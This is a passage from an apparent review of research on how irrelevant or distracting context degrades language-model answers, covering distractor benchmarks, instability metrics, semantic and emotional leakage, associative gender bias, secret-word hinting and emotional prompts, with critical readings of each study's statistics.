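- alone;
- with a random document;
- with a random chat history;
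- with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

Only the random documents and chats are strictly irrelevant. Most hard negatives would count as related or counterfactual context in the five-way scheme. The table shows average scores for five of the seven models, all from 2025.

| Model | Alone | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
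|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Lee and colleagues report a fall of up to 80%, which is for the small model in the bottom row, with hard negatives. The averages are harmonic means, which give low scores extra influence. (The harmonic mean of 80 and 20 is 32, while the ordinary mean is 50.) The small model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which sharply lowered its average. With ordinary means, its fall would be about 45% instead of 80%, and that of Gemini-2.5-Pro would be 29% instead of 38%.

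The losses are still large, and they vary by task. A random document lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 84.4 to 72.0. On Musique, which requires combining facts from several passages, it lowered the score only from 87.3 to 85.0, but a hard negative lowered it to 37.4. On a retail tool-use test, a random document lowered the score from 74.8 to 70.4, and a random chat history lowered it to 40.0. That task is itself a conversation, so the model may more easily confuse an unrelated conversation with it.

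Lee and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to make models misaligned. They cite drops on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. However, their results table lists the two lower scores under hard negatives. With a random document, the models scored 90.0 and 87.0, which is much weaker evidence for their claim.

Agents, which call tools such as a retriever and a calculator over several steps, scored higher than the same models without tools on clean questions, but lower when any of the three kinds of distractor was added. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely on whatever is in their context, and that an early mistake affects later steps. This is plausible, but the comparison of scores does not test it.

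The amount of distracting text matters as well as its kind. Yang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, GSM-DC, to control the number of distractors in a maths problem. Lee and colleagues added between zero and ten hard negatives to each question, and the models' uncertainty about their own output rose steadily as the number of hard negatives increased.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

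Average accuracy can hide distraction if irrelevant text helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose a model has attempted each of 100 test questions many times, so its chance of answering each one correctly is known.

| Number of questions | Chance without added text | Chance with added text |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 50% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

The model gets 72 + 8 = 80 questions right without the added text and an expected 72 + 4 + 4 = 80 with it. Accuracy has not changed, although the model's chance of success changed by 50 percentage points on 16 questions. A user who relied on the model's answer to one of the eight questions that got worse would now receive a wrong answer half the time.

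Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, define two measures that reveal such changes. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the chance of a correct answer to question $i$, the instability over $N$ questions is

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

In the example, it is $16 \times 50 / 100 = 8$ points. The second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average fall among the 10% of questions with the largest falls. These ten questions are the eight that got worse and two that did not change, so the average fall is $8 \times 50 / 10 = 40$ points.

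A model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, even with the same prompt. If it is correct half the time, two runs will differ in correctness half the time. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, estimated how much instability chance alone would produce, and subtracted that. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the raw instability was 6.7 points, and subtracting the estimated 2.1 points due to chance left 4.6.

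The added text was about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings that look like words but mean nothing. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, with reasoning switched off or, for the Gemini model, at its lowest setting. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Fall in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
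| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Grok 4.20 shows the pattern most clearly. Its overall accuracy barely changed, but it lost an average of 21.4 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison, gpt-5.5, was the steadiest. Across four tests, its average accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 4.3 to 12.2 points. Average accuracy sometimes changed more, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

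The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy was 0.00. Measurement noise can't explain this, because each model's changes were fairly consistent when Zhang and colleagues compared one half of its attempts with the other. A developer therefore can't find one model's vulnerable questions by testing a different model. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that a model sometimes got wrong without added text, but these errors didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

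Dilution is unlikely to be the whole cause, because even ten tokens of meaningless strings produced measurable instability. The effect generally grew with length, but the affected questions also changed. For gpt-5.4, the changes from 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those from 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those from 10,000 tokens.

Webpages, random real tokens and earlier questions with their answers also caused instability in gpt-5.4, so the effect is not limited to nonsense strings. On MMLU-Pro, the changes caused by different types of text had an average correlation of 0.37. Some questions are therefore fragile for a given model whatever text is added, while for others the effect depends on the type of text.

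### When irrelevant text helps

Some improvements were large enough to raise the average. The meaningless strings increased gemini-3.1-flash-lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points, from 57.2%. The same strings lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA by 2.0 points, so they did not make the model better in general.

Zhang and colleagues used another model to label the errors that appeared or disappeared when gpt-5.4's accuracy on a question changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, calculation slips made up 62% of the new errors and 37% of the errors that disappeared. Answering a different problem from the one posed made up 6% of the new errors and 21% of those that disappeared. The added text seems to have sometimes kept gpt-5.4 from misreading a question, though it is unclear from the labels how it did so.

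Random strings contain no hint about the expected kind of answer, unlike the sentence about Russian in the earlier example, so these gains must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues also cite Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), who improved performance by inserting a tuned number of repeated meaningless tokens. Tuning makes such a result less surprising, because a search over many harmless changes is likely to find some that help.

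### The role of reasoning

When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-4.1 to write out its reasoning step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The benefit was smaller on SimpleQA, where worst-tail degradation fell from 11.8 to 7.6, probably because reasoning helps more with correcting a calculation than with recalling a fact. Switching gpt-5.4 from no reasoning to a low setting also helped greatly, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further in gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5.

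Lee and colleagues report a less favorable result for reasoning. As distractors became more similar to the question, the models wrote more reasoning tokens and got fewer answers right. They infer that extra reasoning makes performance worse when distractors are present. But a more confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the errors, and then shortening the reasoning would not help. The two studies also used very different distractors. A model can quickly dismiss a string of nonsense, but it may reason about a passage that resembles the question.

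Zhang and colleagues cite *Reasoning Shift*, in which Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found that long irrelevant context made models reason more briefly and less accurately. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on MMLU-Pro, irrelevant text shortened the reasoning of only some models. At the highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b wrote 20% fewer reasoning tokens with the meaningless strings (1,631 compared with 2,041), and its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The count for gpt-5.5 hardly changed, and for gpt-5.4 it rose from 486 to 536.

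### Training models to ignore distractors

Instruction tuning does not seem to make a model less affected by irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues compared two open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, using 1,000 tokens of added text.

| Model | Accuracy | Instability | Fall in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5% | 3.7 | 13.7 |
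| Qwen3.5-9B, tuned | 73.8% | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| gemma-4-12B, base | 58.5% | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| gemma-4-12B, tuned | 78.5% | 8.4 | 40.7 |

Part of the increase in Gemma could result from its higher accuracy, since a model that gets more questions right has more correct answers that irrelevant text can turn into wrong ones. That explanation hardly applies to Qwen, whose accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Results from base models may therefore understate how much irrelevant text impairs the assistants that people use.

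Training models to handle distractors can help, as it did in the flip-flop experiments. Lee and colleagues built a training set of questions with random documents, random chats and hard negatives added. They used it to compare supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones.

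They then added a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). Before answering, the model has to copy or paraphrase the useful part of its context between special tags. A second model compares this extract with a reference passage and grants the reward if the two match. RARE is meant to distinguish a model that found the right passage from one that already knew the answer or guessed it, which the ordinary reward cannot do. The table shows average scores on questions with hard negatives, again as harmonic means.

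| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Special prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| The same with RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing abilities they already had. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and RARE added about two points. The largest model improved only slightly, and most of that improvement came from RARE, since ordinary reinforcement learning added less than a point.

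Lee and colleagues kept the test questions out of the training data, but they used the same procedure to produce the hard negatives for training and testing. The models may therefore have learned to recognise that style of passage as well as to ignore distractors in general. Testing them with distractors from another source would show how much of the gain carries over to other kinds of irrelevant text.

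## Experiments on open-ended writing: unrelated ideas and moods that carry over

A prompt such as "He works as a" has no right answer, so researchers measure the effect of irrelevant text by comparing continuations written with and without it. When Gonen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". American school buses are yellow, but a man's liking for the colour is almost no evidence of his job. The same model wrote that a man who likes ants has ant-covered chocolate as his favourite food, and that a doctor's favourite song is "Stayin' Alive".

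### The leak rate

One odd answer proves little, because the model might have given it anyway. Gonen and colleagues therefore pair each test prompt with a control prompt that lacks the unrelated concept. For the example above, the concept is "yellow" and the control prompt is "He works as a". The model completes both prompts. An embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a vector so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors, then scores how similar each completion is to the concept. If $c$ is the concept, the pair's score is

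$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(c, \text{test}) > \text{sim}(c, \text{control}) \\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equal} \\ 0 & \text{if } \text{sim}(c, \text{test}) < \text{sim}(c, \text{control}) \end{cases}$$

The leak rate is the average score over all pairs. If the concept had no effect, the two completions would come from the same distribution, so each would be equally likely to be closer to "yellow", and the leak rate would be about 0.5, or 50%.

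A leak rate of 75% can mean that the concept influenced only half of the answers. If it pulls the answer towards itself in half of the pairs and has no effect in the rest, the first half scores 1 and the second averages 0.5, which gives 75%. The score also ignores the size of the pull, so a barely detectable association counts as much as an obvious one.

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 test prompts by hand, with concepts such as colours, foods, animals and jobs. They ran 13 models at four temperatures, ten times each where possible. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. The researchers scored only the text up to the first full stop, using three similarity measures.

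### Results across models, temperatures and languages

Every model had a leak rate above 50% on every similarity measure, with rates ranging from 61.2% to 85.5%. The table compares the Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions, with the base model's figure first in each cell.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.8 → 72.6 | 64.9 → 71.7 | 72.8 → 77.8 |
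| Llama-2-13B | 70.4 → 71.5 | 65.1 → 65.2 | 73.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.9 → 75.4 | 63.2 → 66.8 | 75.9 → 78.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.6 → 78.1 | 65.9 → 68.8 | 75.5 → 81.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.6 → 76.3 | 68.1 → 71.2 | 75.2 → 77.3 |

The tuned model leaked more in all 15 comparisons, though the difference for Llama-2-13B was tiny on one measure. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and "school bus driver" is more specific than "teacher". Nobody has tested this explanation by varying what the tuning rewards. Co-author Terra Blevins also said, in an interview with Beeker for *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, that something about this later training makes leakage more likely.

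Leakage rates depend heavily on the similarity measure. GPT-4's rate was 61.2% with SentenceBERT and 84.4% with OpenAI's embeddings for the same outputs. Among the three OpenAI models, GPT-4o leaked most on two measures and GPT-3.5 leaked most on the third. Comparisons are therefore safest within one measure, and a difference of a few points between models may not hold under another.

Human judges confirmed the effect. Two native English speakers who did not know the experiment's purpose read the completions and chose which was more related to the concept, or neither. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's leak rate was 66.7% based on their choices, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% on the automatic measures. The human figure may be lower partly because the judges answered "neither" more often than the automatic measures gave exact ties, and each "neither" moves the rate towards 50%.

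Llama models generally leaked most at a temperature of zero. This may be because the leaked answer is often the most likely one, and higher temperatures make the models choose other answers more often. The GPT models showed no clear pattern.

The effect also appears in Chinese and Hebrew, and in prompts that switch language halfway. When the sentence about liking koalas was in Hebrew and "His favorite food is" was in English, GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". The Hebrew sentence contains no English words for the model to copy, so the association must depend on meaning. Human judges put GPT-4o's leak rates in the Chinese, Hebrew and mixed-language settings between 70.6% and 78.4%. A word's meaning can also leak when the prompt uses the word in a different sense. After a sentence about a woman who got cold feet when it was her turn to speak, GPT-4 wrote that she stayed at home the next day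 with a hurt ankle.

In longer texts, a leaked concept can shape the whole plot. When GPT-4o was asked for a story about a child named Coral, it set the story in a seaside town with friendly crabs and a basket for collecting shells. When asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. Leak rates for 23 such names and five pan colours ranged from 58% to 79%, depending on the measure.

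Gonen and colleagues chose concepts with strong associations because these make leakage easiest to detect. The leakage rates they found show that the effect is widespread among models, but not how often it occurs in everyday prompts.

### Small models and stock answers

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, expected small models to leak less because they have learned fewer associations. She tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the original prompts and on 720 new ones about colours, such as "The flowerpot is red. The flower is a".

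| Model | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5B | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3B | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest model had the lowest rate in three columns and the second lowest in the fourth. The pattern is otherwise irregular, partly because the 3B model tended to repeat the concept outright. For example, after a mention of a cake with tangerine orange icing, it described the candles as tangerine orange too.

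Smilga's examples show why the smallest model scored low. Given "The house was painted" with four different colours, followed by "She saw a", it continued each time with a tree in the yard. The 7B model wrote about a ghostly figure after charcoal black and a squirrel on the roof after chestnut brown. A model that always gives the same answer gets a leak rate of exactly 50%, because every pair is a tie. A model can therefore score low because it ignores irrelevant text or because it ignores most of its prompt. Smilga argues on these grounds that leakage is a by-product of learned associations and can make writing richer.

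### Concepts that belong to someone else

When a model gives a koala lover eucalyptus leaves, it might be building an exaggerated profile of one person. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by attaching the concept to somebody else:

- Same person: "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- Different person: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

The experiments covered 246 concepts and nine models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and the base and tuned versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the two names differed, the concept still leaked into the output of all nine models, and in four of them it leaked more than when the names matched. A profile of Henry gives no information about what Michael eats, so the concept's presence in the prompt is enough to cause leakage. The explanation from training would predict this, since it does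 not depend on who likes koalas.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether gender stereotypes spread in the same way. They collected 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store, and put them in two kinds of sentence. In the direct condition, the person engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the concept is only part of the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). A question about the person's likely gender followed each sentence. The control for the indirect condition was "Someone was walking down the street".

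The models answered "female" 14.2% of the time with the control sentence and 34.8% of the time when the scene contained a concept associated with women. Across all the concepts, the indirect condition shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as the direct condition did. Chen and colleagues call this associative gender bias.

Asking for a likely gender invites a guess, which might itself produce the stereotype. A second measurement avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues gave four base models only the first sentence and compared the probability that the next word would be female, such as "She", with the probability that it would be male, such as "He". The measure is the change in log-odds relative to the control:

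$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})}\bigg|_{\text{concept}} - \ln\frac{P(\text{female})}{P(\text{male})}\bigg|_{\text{control}}$$

They reversed the sign for concepts associated with men, so a positive value always means a shift towards the stereotype. The average was 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, which means shopping at the cosmetics store multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2, and walking past it by about 1.9. With the four models pooled, 119 of the 124 concepts shifted the odds towards the stereotype in the indirect condition.

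Some of the indirect sentences carry a little evidence about gender. In these, someone sees an online advertisement for a shop or receives an email about a course, and advertisers often choose their audience by gender. Waiting for a bus in front of the shop gives less evidence. The published averages pool all these sentences, so part of the shift may be a reasonable inference. Gender-neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the odds slightly towards "She" in the indirect condition, by 0.11 to 0.23, which suggests the control sentence was not a perfect match. The overall average reverses the signs for male concepts, which cancels this offset.

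Tests for bias usually attach the stereotyped concept to the person in question, so they would miss a model that changes its answer because of a shop in the background. Blevins told Beeker that racial and gender bias can be seen as high-impact cases of semantic leakage, probably with the same underlying mechanism. The results of Chen and colleagues fit that view but cover only outputs and probabilities, so they cannot show that bias and leakage share a mechanism inside the models.

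### Expression leakage

Köprü and colleagues asked whether a mood carries over in the same way as a concept. Their first dataset, HEXL, has 60 hand-written openings, such as "Her passion is". They added a positive, neutral or negative sentence to each opening, making 180 test prompts, and used the opening alone as the control. Every prompt starts with the instruction "Complete the sentence".

A program built the second dataset, AEXL, from web text. The dataset has 200 openings and 600 test prompts. A sentiment classifier labeled a large collection of sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and the program sampled from those labeled most confidently. It cut some of the neutral sentences short to make openings, then combined each opening with sentences of all three kinds. The added negative sentences average 12.7 tokens and the positive ones 9.8, so mood and length vary together. The averages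 in HEXL are closer, between 8.5 and 9.4 tokens.

To measure the mood of an output, Köprü and colleagues took its first sentence, removed any repetition of the prompt, and passed the rest to a classifier trained on Twitter posts. The classifier returns three probabilities, for negative, neutral and positive, which sum to 1. If $l$ is the mood of the added sentence, the score for expression leakage is

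$$EL = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_{\text{test}}[l] > P_{\text{control}}[l] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The leak rate is again the average score. The following example uses real prompts from HEXL with invented probabilities.

| Added sentence | Opening | Mood $l$ | $P_{\text{control}}[l]$ | $P_{\text{test}}[l]$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I lost my keys on the way here. | Her passion is | Negative | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1 |
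| I received a heartfelt compliment from a stranger. | Her passion is | Positive | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
| I missed the morning bus again. | The music sounded is | Negative | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1 |
| I unwrapped an unexpected gift this morning. | The music sounded is | Positive | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |

The leak rate is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75$. The missed bus counts as much as the lost keys, although it changed the probability by only one point. The average change over the four prompts is 6.5 points, so a high leak rate does not necessarily mean a large change in mood. A tie would score 0 here but 0.5 in Gonen and colleagues' version, so this version is slightly stricter.

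A more serious weakness is that the leak rate compares emotional additions with no addition at all, leaving out the neutral sentences that Köprü and colleagues also wrote. Part of the measured leakage could therefore come from adding a sentence rather than from its mood. Suppose that adding any sentence, whatever its mood, changes the probabilities of negative, neutral and positive output from 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Every negative or positive addition would then score 1, although its mood made no difference. Comparing the emotional additions with the neutral ones would remove this problem.

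### Checking the claims against the results

Köprü and colleagues tested six small models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, each in a base and a tuned version. They ran the tuned models again with an instruction to ignore irrelevant information in the prompt. The table gives the leak rates.

| Model | HEXL, base | HEXL, tuned | HEXL, tuned, told to ignore | AEXL, base | AEXL, tuned | AEXL, tuned, told to ignore |
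|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Every rate is above 0.5, and every model shows a statistically significant rise in the probability of the added mood. The claims about what increases or reduces leakage warrant more caution.

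Köprü and colleagues report that larger models in a family leak less than smaller ones. Without the instruction to ignore, this holds for seven of the eight combinations of family, version and dataset. The exception is the Llama base models on HEXL, whose rates are 0.73, 0.75 and 0.74 from smallest to largest. They also write that leakage in the Llama family fell by 16 points as size increased eightfold, but the largest fall in their table is 14 points, for the tuned models on AEXL.

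Instruction tuning has no consistent effect. On HEXL it lowered the rate by 8 and 9 points in the two larger Llama models and changed the other four models by 3 points or less. On AEXL it raised the rate in five of the six models, by up to 14 points. The significance tests compare test prompts with control prompts within one model, not one model with another, so they do not show which of these differences are real. HEXL has only 120 positive and negative prompts. If each prompt is counted once, a rate of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 4 points, so most of the differences on that dataset could be noise.

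The paper also contradicts itself about prompting. Its abstract says prompting cannot mitigate expression leakage, but its introduction lists as a contribution that targeted prompting can. The results support the abstract. Telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ignore irrelevant information lowered its leakage rate from 0.65 to 0.60 on HEXL but raised it from 0.66 to 0.70 on AEXL, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's rate rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on AEXL. In Shi and colleagues' work, a similar instruction modestly improved results on maths problems, where the irrelevant sentence was easier to define.

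Negative sentences produced higher leak rates than positive ones, particularly in base models. Köprü and colleagues suggest that negative wording gives a stronger cue, but the scoring could also explain the difference. A phrase like "Her passion is" probably leads to a cheerful continuation on its own. If the control output is already 95% positive, adding a sentence about a compliment from a stranger can hardly raise that figure, while a sentence about lost keys could raise the negative figure much more. The same asymmetry would appear if adding any sentence made the text gloomier. Here too, the outputs that followed neutral sentences could help to separate the explanations.

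In the same experiment, the rates of semantic leakage on these prompts were between 0.65 and 0.91, so the added sentences affected the subject of the completions as well as their mood. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completed "She received an angry phone call. The painting reveals" with a dark secret about her husband's past, which continues both the anger and the domestic quarrel that the call suggests. Semantic leakage on these prompts mostly fell as Qwen's tuned models grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, whereas Smilga mostly found a rise in the same three models. The two studies used different prompts and output lengths, so the effect of size on semantic leakage in small models remains unclear.

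### The objection that leakage is good writing

None of these studies asked people to complete the same prompts, which would show how much of the effect is ordinary coherence. Readers expect a novelist who opens a scene with an angry phone call to keep the tension going, and a model that does the same has arguably understood the task. Readers also assume that adjacent sentences belong together, so someone asked to continue "He likes ants. His favorite food is" might also mention ants, if only as a joke. Gonen and colleagues define semantic leakage as a stronger connection than natural text would show, but the leak rate compares a model only with itself.

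The objection works well for prompts that read like the start of a story. The phone call and the painting plausibly involve the same woman. A story about a child called Coral can reasonably take place by the sea, and someone who has just watched a flamenco concert might well eat paella afterwards. For these prompts, a leak rate above 50% doesn't show a fault. The prompt about lost keys is less clear, because the narrator lost the keys and someone else has the passion, but a gloomy continuation would still suit the scene.

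It works poorly for the idioms, since no careful writer would injure a character's ankle because she was nervous about speaking. It also can't justify guessing that a person is a woman because they waited for a bus outside a cosmetics store. That prompt is a factual question, and the right response is that the scene doesn't indicate the person's gender. The blue pan is an intermediate case. Blueberry pancakes are harmless, but a user who mentions a blue pan is probably not asking for blue food.

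A model is much less justified in continuing the mood of earlier text when the user has asked it to disregard irrelevant material. The tuned models in the expression leakage study still had rates between 0.60 and 0.86 under that instruction. One could argue that when a model is asked to complete a sentence, the preceding sentence is not obviously irrelevant. A better test would tell the model exactly which material to leave out.

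### Words that the model must not hint at

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that belonged to a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a stricter condition, the writer also had to avoid any theme, image or word choice associated with the secret.

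| Writer | Told not to hint | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The secret word never appeared in a story. But when it was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow, and when it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man polishing a large lens at the top of a spiral staircase. Because the models were instructed not to hint at the word, these details cannot be explained as an attempt to follow a theme the user wanted.

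In the stricter condition, most results fell well below 50%, so the guesser reliably chose the wrong story. The secret word still influenced the writers, who steered so far away from it that the other story looked more like it. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than ninety miles an hour. The stricter instruction did make the exact word harder to guess. A guesser with 20 attempts named it in 2 of 210 cases, compared with 45 of 210 before.

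Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, report an effect in a different direction. When they told models to avoid a concept, the resulting text was closer to that concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, is much smaller than most of those in the secret-word experiment, and they measured similarity instead of using a guesser. Across the studies, naming a concept in order to exclude it had a detectable effect on the text.

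How much the secret word leaks depends heavily on the kind of text. Short jokes revealed nothing about it, with results between 46% and 55%, because the models fell back on stock jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. As with Smilga's tree in the yard, the low leakage reflects a lack of variety. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 was clearly above chance. Stories, by contrast, require many free choices of setting, character and image, and the secret word can influence each one.

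Leakage also rose with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while the 70-billion-parameter model reached 84%. However, by default the same model wrote the stories and guessed the secrets, so the small models may also have been poor at guessing. Guessing ability does affect the results. Opus identified the secrets in DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

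### Stored memories in assistants

A secret word is an artificial kind of irrelevant text, but many chat assistants add something similar to real prompts when they insert stored facts about a user into later conversations. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user whose stored profile says they enjoy a lively home and often organise small reunions. The user then asks what to buy for a moody cat. The paper reports that the profile considerably raised the probabilities of words such as "lively" and "reunion" appearing in the answer, which were almost zero without it.

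*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, found that memory systems retrieve many entries even when the question is unrelated to earlier conversations. The memories also made the tone of the replies more approving. This resembles expression leakage, but a stored belief can be relevant to the question, so the approval may be a response to the user's opinion rather than a carried-over mood.

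The coherence objection is weak here, because a user who asks about a cat has not written the opening of a story about parties. Organising the memories better helps somewhat. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped memories by area of life instead of listing them without structure. Across seven models, the best version of this method reduced leakage from one area into another by 8.8% on average, without changing the models or the content of the memories.

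## Experiments on emotional wording: effects on answers and advice

When a user mentions being worried, angry or delighted, the wording can change the mood of a model's writing. It might also change whether the model answers correctly or what it advises. Two early studies reported that emotional phrases made models more accurate. Later tests found mostly small changes in accuracy, but there is some evidence that tone affects medical advice.

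### EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary task instructions. They called the method EmotionPrompt and based its 11 phrases on psychological theories of human motivation. They tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8% on 24 mostly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 115% on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

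*NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) then tested ten negative phrases, such as "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set", on the same two collections and reported improvements of 12.89% and 46.25%. If encouragement and discouragement both help, the benefit may not depend on which emotion the phrase expresses.

The table shows average scores across models given human-written instructions. On BIG-Bench, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to human experts.

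| Test | Instruction alone | Average of all phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionPrompt, Instruction Induction, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| EmotionPrompt, Instruction Induction, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| EmotionPrompt, BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| NegativePrompt, Instruction Induction, no examples | 56.08 | 54.37 | 62.03 |
| NegativePrompt, Instruction Induction, five examples | 59.47 | 64.15 | 67.62 |
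| NegativePrompt, BIG-Bench | 14.31 | 14.96 | 18.37 |

The reported improvements match the last column, not the one before it. The 8% is the average of four relative gains from the best phrase, two with human-written instructions and two with program-generated ones. With the average phrase, the 8% would be about 2%, and the 12.89% for NegativePrompt would be about 3%. The 115% averages a 17% gain with human-written instructions and a 213% gain with generated ones. The 213% gain is a rise of about five points, from a score of only 2.39 without a phrase.

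Choosing the best phrase after seeing the results produces an apparent gain even when no phrase works. If ten phrases have no effect and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten will on average score about 3 points too high. Some tasks in the NegativePrompt study had only 15 or 16 test items, so one answer could change a score by more than 6 points.

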